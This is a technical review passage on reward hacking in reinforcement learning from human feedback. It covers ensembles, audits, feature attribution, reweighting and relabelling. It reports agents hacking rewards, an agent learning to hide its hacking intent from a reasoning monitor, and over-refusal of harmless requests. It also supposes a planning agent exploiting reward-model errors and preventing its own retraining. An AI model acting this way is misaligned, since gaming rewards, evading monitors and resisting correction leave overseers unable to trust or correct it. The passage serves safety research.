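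Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. With PPO, the ensemble's cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty to restrain the policy, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, with a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, and that ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not prevent some reward hacks, because every member made similar errors.

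Each ensemble member's error is the sum of a shared part b and an individual part uᵢ. Members disagree only because of their individual parts, so b can be any size without raising the variance of their scores. Suppose b is 3 and the individual parts are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of five scores is then about 2.4 too high on average.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons can learn the same mistakes from them. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, every member can learn to reward length, and all five will then give padded answers similarly high scores. Members that start from the same pretrained network may also share its weaknesses.

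Coste and colleagues trained the reward models in each ensemble on identical data, varying only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The noise in the labels was random, so the models did not learn a consistent false preference from it. The results are therefore good evidence that ensembles handle random error, but weaker evidence about systematic mistakes by human raters.

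Reward models can also disagree more about a good answer if it is unfamiliar. Coste and colleagues note that using the lowest of the models' scores can reduce performance because it is so conservative. A strong penalty on disagreement can likewise suppress improvements along with hacks.

Much of the later work tries to use less memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that an ensemble of large reward models needs more of both, even when its members are built with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The paper looks for a measure of uncertainty that a designer could add to a single reward model after training.

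*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save compute. Several output layers can share one network, although LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking in an earlier comparison. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one. More recent reward models use a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each input to specialised parts of the network, but this generally increases the compute needed for scoring.

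These ways of saving compute can weaken disagreement between reward models as a warning of errors. Output layers that share a network also share the errors it introduces. A model made by averaging the parameters of several reward models may be more accurate than the originals, but it returns a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### Auditing the current policy against trusted labels

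If all the reward models in a group share an error, labels from outside the group can expose it. In an on-policy audit, the designer samples outputs from the current policy, obtains a trusted label for each and compares the labels with the rewards. The samples must be recent so that the audit tests the reward model on the behaviour it is currently reinforcing.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) carried out such an audit at every step of training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, a language model about 15 times as large, which estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. The judge did not see the reference answers.

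They first calibrated the judge by adjusting its probabilities to match how often answers were correct, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. The adjustment had two parameters and did not change during training. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 should be correct.

At each of 100 steps, the policy produced eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers over the run. A program checked every answer against the answer key and recorded the result, which was not used in training. The average reward minus the share of correct answers stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 throughout, so the judge was slightly too harsh on average, by a similar amount as the policy learned. A judge that used the same underlying model and calibration procedure, but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions, had a gap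 between −0.09 and −0.13.

The stability of the gap matters more than its size, because overoptimisation would have increased the gap. The policy also improved on a separate set of 500 problems, where its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

An average gap can miss serious errors. If a policy is right 75% of the time, a judge that gave every answer a score of 0.75 would have a gap of zero but be useless as a reward. Its calibration error would also be zero, because this measure groups answers by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct answers. An audit must therefore also test whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time.

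A second run shows how calibration can fail when only the tasks change. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same initial policy with the same calibrated judge, but on 1,758 problems the policy mostly got wrong. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, so it now overestimated accuracy after underestimating it in the first run. At a cutoff of 0.5, it approved 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, these rates imply that about two in five approved answers were wrong.

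The policy still improved on these problems, and the share of wrong answers that the judge approved stayed steady, so the policy showed no sign of learning to exploit the judge. But the reward was less informative, and the policy appeared to learn less than one trained on the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

These results come from one random seed, one small policy and one subject, and the authors' company built the judge. A run of 100 steps also gives little evidence of what would happen with much longer optimisation, or with a policy as capable as its judge.

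The audit took little effort only because an answer key existed. The judge is attractive because it can score work that has no reference answer, but people would have to label that work for an audit. In the first run, the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the actual outcome was 0.077. An estimate of the average gap from 100 independent labels would therefore have a 95% margin of about ±0.05, which is as large as the gap itself, so an audit of that size could detect only a large drift. With 1,000 labels, the margin would be about ±0.02.

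### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which requires no new labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The reward model was more accurate on two benchmarks for comparing answers, scoring 95.1% against 89.1% on RM-Bench and 89.4% against 85.2% on RewardBench 2. But it was less accurate than the judge at deciding whether a single answer sampled from a language model was correct, scoring 66.8% against 73.5%.

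The reward model's raw scores were also badly calibrated on that task. Converted to probabilities, they averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The experiments did not include training a policy on this reward model, so they do not show which of the two would have produced the better policy.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not reflect how well it works for selecting answers, guiding a search or reinforcement learning. A benchmark's answers stay fixed while training changes the policy's answers, so a reward model can score well on the benchmark and still miss a new hack that appears in none of the benchmark's answers. The relearning experiments described earlier revealed a similar problem.

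### What a clean audit shows

Suppose an auditor checks 300 independent responses from the current policy and finds no failures. If the policy's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%.

| Responses checked, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
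|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Halving the upper limit on the failure rate takes twice as many labels. If the auditor had found one failure in the 300 instead of none, the limit would be about 1.6%. Even a failure rate of 1% may be far from safe, since a system that gives a million responses would then fail 10,000 times.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit on the true failure rate doubles to about 2%. The raters misled by the simulated robot hand, for example, could have approved all 300 samples. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but 300 successive steps from one trajectory are not.

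The 1% limit applies only to the policy that produced the audited responses, on the kind of tasks in the audit. Suppose this policy uses a hack once in 10,000 responses. An audit of 300 responses will miss the hack 97% of the time. If the reward model scores the hack too highly, further training can make it common. The new policy may then use it in half of its responses, even though the limit was correct for the old policy.

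If the designer can limit how far the policy has changed, part of the guarantee survives. Best-of-16 sampling makes any response at most 16 times as likely as before, so a 1% limit for the original policy becomes a 16% limit for the selected answers. For a trained policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the previous section gives a new failure rate of at most

p + √(p(1 − p)χ²).

With p = 1% and a χ² divergence of 1, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%. At a divergence of 99, it reaches 100%, so the old audit no longer gives a useful limit. A designer therefore has to repeat the audit during training and change its tasks when the policy's tasks change.

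An auditor can make better use of the labels by choosing which responses to check. Optimisation moves a policy towards high scores, so the auditor could take 300 random samples from the top-scoring 1% of responses. If none were failures, the auditor could be 95% confident that failures with scores that high make up at most about one in 10,000 of all responses. This check would miss failures with lower scores, so a random audit of all responses would still be needed.

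### Finding which features drive the reward

An audit can show that a score is wrong without showing why. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to identify the features responsible for the error by comparing a language model before and after RLHF. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, since responses that became more common during training presumably earned more reward.

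The method turns this idea into a reward function by training a network on small sets of responses to the same prompt. Each set contains one response from the trained model and, by default, four from the original. The network learns to give the highest score to the response from the trained model. Its scores approximate the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each response's probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This requires only samples from the two language models, not access to the reward model used in training.

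A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the first network's internal activations into a small number of active features. Because the final layer is linear, each feature contributes a specific amount to the score. Beigi and colleagues then collect known examples of a hack and look for features whose contributions to those examples' scores are positive and unusually large.

For example, suppose a feature associated with repeating the question normally adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.6 in the hacked examples. That increase is four standard deviations, so the method, which has a threshold of two, flags the feature. A feature for useful detail might add 1.7 in the hacked examples, but if it normally adds 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the increase is only 0.4 standard deviations and the method does not flag it.

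Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case, which these figures contradict.)

The flagged features were then used to distinguish hacked responses from ordinary ones. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen hacked response above a randomly chosen ordinary one; random ranking would score 0.5.

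| Type of hack | Proxy reward | Simple rule for that hack | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation of a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The features also had recognisable meanings. For excessive length, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restating points and adding needless caveats. Further training with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

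A ranking this good can still produce many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 60% of hacked responses and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. These rates are compatible with a value of 0.91 in the table. If 1% of responses are hacks, 10,000 responses will produce about 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The flags would be useful for choosing which responses to audit, but not for rejecting responses automatically.

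Beigi and colleagues acknowledge two larger limitations. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so someone must already have found the hack, and the method works after training. A developer could apply it to saved versions of a policy during training, but would have to fit a new reconstruction each time. The correlation in their tests fell from 0.89 with 50,000 pairs of responses to 0.79 with 5,000, so using fewer pairs to save compute would make each reconstruction less faithful. They leave detection during training as an open problem.

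Other methods inspect the networks during training. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which alter the policy's outputs and measure how the score changes. If changing the formatting affects the score more than damaging the content does, the recent gains may come from formatting. These tests can expose a superficial preference that a whole ensemble shares, but only if the designer thinks to test for it.

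Another method tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues review, these activations shrank sharply as the policy began to ignore the prompt and rely on a high-scoring template. The measurement takes very little compute, but it would not detect a hack that responds closely to the prompt, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion.

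### When training uses the warning signal

All these signals become less reliable if training also optimises against them. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often use a training-time signal as a penalty or to decide when to stop, which puts it under the same optimisation pressure as the reward. A penalty on ensemble disagreement, for example, lowers the scores of hacks on which the members disagree, so training favours hacks that all the members score highly. Low disagreement then becomes weaker evidence that a response is good.

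Baker and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, found this effect with a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning. The monitor detected reward hacking better than one that saw only the agent's actions. When training also penalised the reasoning the monitor flagged, the agent could learn to keep hacking without writing down its intention.

If a designer retrains the reward model on audit labels, the model's accuracy on the audited responses no longer shows how well it will score others, so the next audit needs new samples and labels.

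## Choosing training data to reduce the error

Audit labels correct a reward model only after the policy has started to produce behaviour that the model misjudges. A designer can act earlier by choosing the seed dataset, having a person label hypothetical behaviour, or reweighting old labels. New labels on the policy's own outputs can then correct some of the remaining errors.

### What a seed dataset must contain

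Opryshko and colleagues require a seed dataset without hacking because an evaluator that learns from observed rewards cannot otherwise distinguish progress on the task from a hack. If the seed data for Box Moving included a press of the faulty tile, that press would have a label of +5, and no other label would contradict it.

Excluding hacks from the training data is necessary but not sufficient. In a hack-free dataset, the observed and intended rewards agree on every transition, so the data cannot show which one the designer wants at the tile. The gate therefore has to evaluate the hack by its effects on parts of the environment that the data do cover. In Box Moving, for example, the hack involves stepping on down-arrows, which are worth −1 in the seed data.

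If the seed data contained only up-arrows, and the reward model generalised from them that every tile gives +1, the hacking policy would score 15.7 over 30 steps, the same as the legitimate one. MCVL accepts ties, so it would not reject the hacking policy. The seed data therefore have to include the penalties that a hack would incur. In Rocks and Diamonds, the data show that a rock in the goal area loses a point, and in Absent Supervisor, that crossing the punishment cell is bad. An evaluator has no such basis for rejecting a hack whose only harm is of a kind absent from the seed data.

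Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL with different amounts of pretraining in Box Moving. Without seed data, MCVL gave no protection against the hack. It avoided the hack in some random seeds after 100 steps of pretraining, and in all ten after 300. Most of the agents had not learned the best policy for the Safe version after 300 steps, so the evaluator could rank policies correctly before the agent was good at the task.

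This is very little data, but Box Moving is small enough that 300 steps can visit each position many times. With ten successes in ten seeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Safe environments and random behaviour

To build a Safe version of an environment, the designer must already know about the hack, or at least which part of the environment to remove. The evaluator must then generalise from the Safe version to the Full one. In the tests with extra supervisors and missing walls, MCVL became less reliable as the difference between the two versions grew.

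Random behaviour in the Full environment avoids both problems if it rarely triggers the hack, as in the robot tasks. In Box Moving, it would trigger the hack quickly. A random walk takes only about 40 steps on average to get from one end of a seven-cell corridor to the other, so 300 random steps would usually include many presses of the faulty tile.

If each random step triggers a hack with probability q, independently of the others, a dataset of N steps is free of hacks with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For 10,000 steps, this probability is at least 95% only if q is below about one in 200,000. A larger random dataset covers more ordinary behaviour, but it is also more likely to contain a hack.

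Random data are safe in the robot tasks because the behaviour is unskilled, and more skilled data could be worse. In Reacher, Opryshko and colleagues found that the base learner discovers the hack when the target is inside the small region that gives the bonus, because holding the arm at the target then triggers the bonus. A person demonstrating the task honestly would trigger it in the same way. The designer would have to find and remove such trajectories. Opryshko and colleagues suggest filtering as one alternative and pretraining on a simpler task as another.

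### Labelling hypothetical behaviour

A person who labels behaviour directly can supply the intended reward in situations where a hack is possible, which hack-free observed rewards can't do. The difficulty is showing the person those situations without letting the agent cause harm in them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early solution, ReQueST, which generates hypothetical trajectories and asks a user to label them before the agent acts.

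ReQueST first trains a generative model on data from random behaviour. This model estimates which starting states are likely and how actions change them. The algorithm then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions. Only then does an agent plan its actions using the learned reward.

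Each cycle produces one trajectory for each of four versions of J.

| The search maximises | Purpose of the query |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions |
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the model overrates |
| The negative of predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Cover more kinds of behaviour |

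Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who labelled behaviour according to a known true reward. In a navigation task on a square map, the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right corner and had to go around the trap.

The initial demonstrations contained neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going still further in that direction was also good. The first queries for high predicted reward therefore showed states in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it. The final model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that obtained labels only for behaviour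 in the training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The second domain was MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The training environment supplied only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST classified the new digits much more accurately than the baseline. The third domain was a car-racing game with images as input, where training and testing had the same starting conditions. ReQueST again did better, mainly because the baselines' queries were repetitive and seldom showed the car leaving the road. Leaving out the queries for low predicted reward hurt performance the most in this game, whereas disagreement queries were the most useful in navigation.

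The first two results provide little evidence about whether a model can generate unfamiliar states. In navigation, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, including the trap. They call this set-up a sanity check. In MNIST, the generative model trained on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment. The experiments therefore show that labels for unfamiliar states help once a model can generate those states. In both domains, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, when the test conditions matched the training conditions.

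Car racing was a more serious test of a learned generative model. Without extra constraints, the search produced trajectories that a person could not understand, so every query had to start from a real state and follow the learned dynamics. This kept the queries realistic but made them less able to reach unfamiliar states.

A generative model trained on random behaviour may also be inaccurate for states that only a skilled agent reaches, where many hacks occur. A model trained in the Safe version of Box Moving could not generate examples of the faulty tile for a person to judge. Training the model in the full environment requires exploring that environment first, which may cause the harm that hypothetical queries are meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues suggest training it on safe demonstrations, or reusing one model for many tasks so that the exploration happens only once. They also note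 that a person may be unable to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as managing a transit system.

### Reweighting old labels

RLHF usually trains the reward model on comparisons of the initial policy's responses, but the reward model then has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ordinary reward model training can therefore fail even with unlimited data.

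The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the intended reward exactly. Suppose a single feature x describes each response, the intended reward is 2x − x², and the reward model can only be a straight line. If the labelled responses are spread evenly around x = 0, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2, so training pushes x upwards. The intended reward peaks at x = 1 and falls to zero at x = 2, but the line keeps rising. More labels spread the same way would leave the slope at 2. If the labelled responses were instead spread evenly around x = 1.5, the slope would be −1 and training would push x back down.

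The best parameters therefore depend on which responses the reward model has to score accurately. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it does not approach the correct value as the data grow, and here the correct value changes with the policy. This problem would disappear if the reward model could represent the curve exactly, because enough data from either region would then identify the whole curve.

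Ackermann and colleagues' method corrects the fit with importance weights. If π₀ is the policy that produced the labelled responses A and B, and π is the current policy, the comparison between them gets the weight

w = π(A)π(B) / (π₀(A)π₀(B)).

If both responses in an old comparison are twice as likely under the current policy as under the original one, that comparison counts four times as much in the weighted loss. On average, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on comparisons between responses from the current policy. The correction needs no new labels, but it requires the original policy's probability for every labelled response.

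The weights can have high variance because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so small changes multiply. If the current policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a pair 5% more likely, the weight is about 130, and if 5% less likely, about 0.006. A few comparisons can then dominate the fit. The weighted data are worth roughly N/(1 + χ²)² ordinary comparisons, where N is the actual number and χ² is the divergence between the two policies, assumed to be the same for every prompt. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs, which would be worth about 2,800 at a χ² of 9 and about 28 at a χ² of 99.

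The same difficulty appears in their error bound, which grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is ten times as high, offsetting it typically takes about 100 times as many comparisons. No weight can help with a hack that appears in none of the labelled responses.

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which would turn even a weight of 10⁴⁰ into about 1.1. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses. Each time, they also reset the value function and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reasoning that the reward model was now more accurate for that policy.

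The win rate is how often the final policy's answer was rated better than a reference answer, using a large reward model in place of human raters. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 62.9% for ordinary PPO and 73.6% for the full method with three stages of training, averaged over three seeds. The full method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with larger models and on a chatbot task, where the gains were only about three percentage points. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, the full method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

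A separate test with one seed tried parts of the method by themselves.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced most of the two-stage gain. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the usual variation between seeds. Since the flattened weights were all close to 1, the language-model results are weak evidence that reweighting itself improved the reward model.

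A small two-dimensional example supports reweighting more clearly. It used the full weights and a reward model with only four hidden units, too few to represent a true reward with many peaks. Ordinary training stalled, while reweighted training came close to the best policy in three stages. The method may therefore work best when the policies are still close enough to use the full weights.

Moving the reference at each stage also lets the policy go further from the behaviour that people originally labelled, which is safe only if the reward model has become accurate near the new reference.

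### Collecting new labels in rounds

Labelling the current policy's responses avoids the variance problem and adds information that reweighting cannot. It also supplies more examples at high scores, where reward models tend to be poorly calibrated, because a trained policy produces many high-scoring responses and the initial policy produces few.

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimisation decreased over four rounds, but the benefit depended on which comparisons carried over between rounds. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The next reward model trained on only the latest comparisons, on all of them, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Using all of them worked best, though some of the advantage may come from quantity, since the fourth reward model then had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Old comparisons may also keep the model from repeating errors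 that earlier rounds corrected.

The worst combination used the constant-size sample and continued training from the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues note that a policy trained repeatedly can lose variety in its responses, leaving later rounds little to reinforce, and may be unable to unlearn bad behaviour. Restarting from the original policy avoids these problems but discards the earlier training. Their policy had only 410 million parameters. The labels came from a reward model, so these labels contained none of the systematic mistakes that real raters might repeat in every round.

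Relabelling usually corrects a hack only after the policy has learned it, because a small sample of responses will probably miss a hack while it is rare. Once training has made the hack appear in 10% of responses, a round of 2,000 will contain about 200 examples, and the next reward model can learn from them. This delay is acceptable if each use of the hack does little harm.

### Agents that find errors by planning

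Repeatedly retraining the reward model may not prevent harm from an agent that can plan. Suppose the labels are always right but impractical to use at every step, so the agent optimises a reward model that the designer keeps retraining. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a hack before training can reinforce it, which gives people a chance to see it. An agent with a good model of the world could find a high-scoring plan by reasoning alone. If the reward model overrates the result and the first attempt does irreversible damage, the correct label comes too late to prevent it.

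Such an agent might obtain the reward model's parameters, compute which inputs would receive extreme scores, and look for actions that produce those inputs. Researchers who have searched this way for the image that a classifier rates most dog-like have found strange patterns instead of pictures of dogs. The agent might also foresee that people will retrain the reward model after seeing the result. Retraining would be a loss according to its current reward model, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it, like the agent that avoided the user in the rocks and diamonds example.

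Some recent evidence supports the premise about planning. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly came across hacks through random exploration, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and hack on purpose, sometimes in several steps. But relabelling can still correct a deliberate hack if developers can observe it and survive the first attempt, so the argument also depends on the assumption that a single plan can do irreversible damage.

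Reward models may become more accurate as they become more capable, so that even the plans they rate highest are reasonably good. This would require them to generalise well across everything the agent could bring about, which is much more demanding than resisting small changes to familiar inputs.

Another defence is to penalise plans with unfamiliar outcomes. Recognising that an outcome is unfamiliar should be easier than judging how good it is. But the agent could still look for unfamiliar outcomes that are misclassified as familiar, and the penalty would also discourage valuable changes. If the penalty is strong enough, the agent might even score higher by stopping people from changing the world. Restricting the agent to a small set of approved plans would be safer but could make it nearly useless.

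ReQueST suggests searching for the plans that the reward model rates highest and having a person label them before the agent carries any of them out. The planning that would let an agent exploit the reward model's errors then helps the designer correct them before they cause harm. This works only if the search finds the errors that the agent would find, the generative model predicts their harmful consequences, and the person recognises those consequences as harmful. An agent that plans better than the designer's search could still find an error that the search missed.
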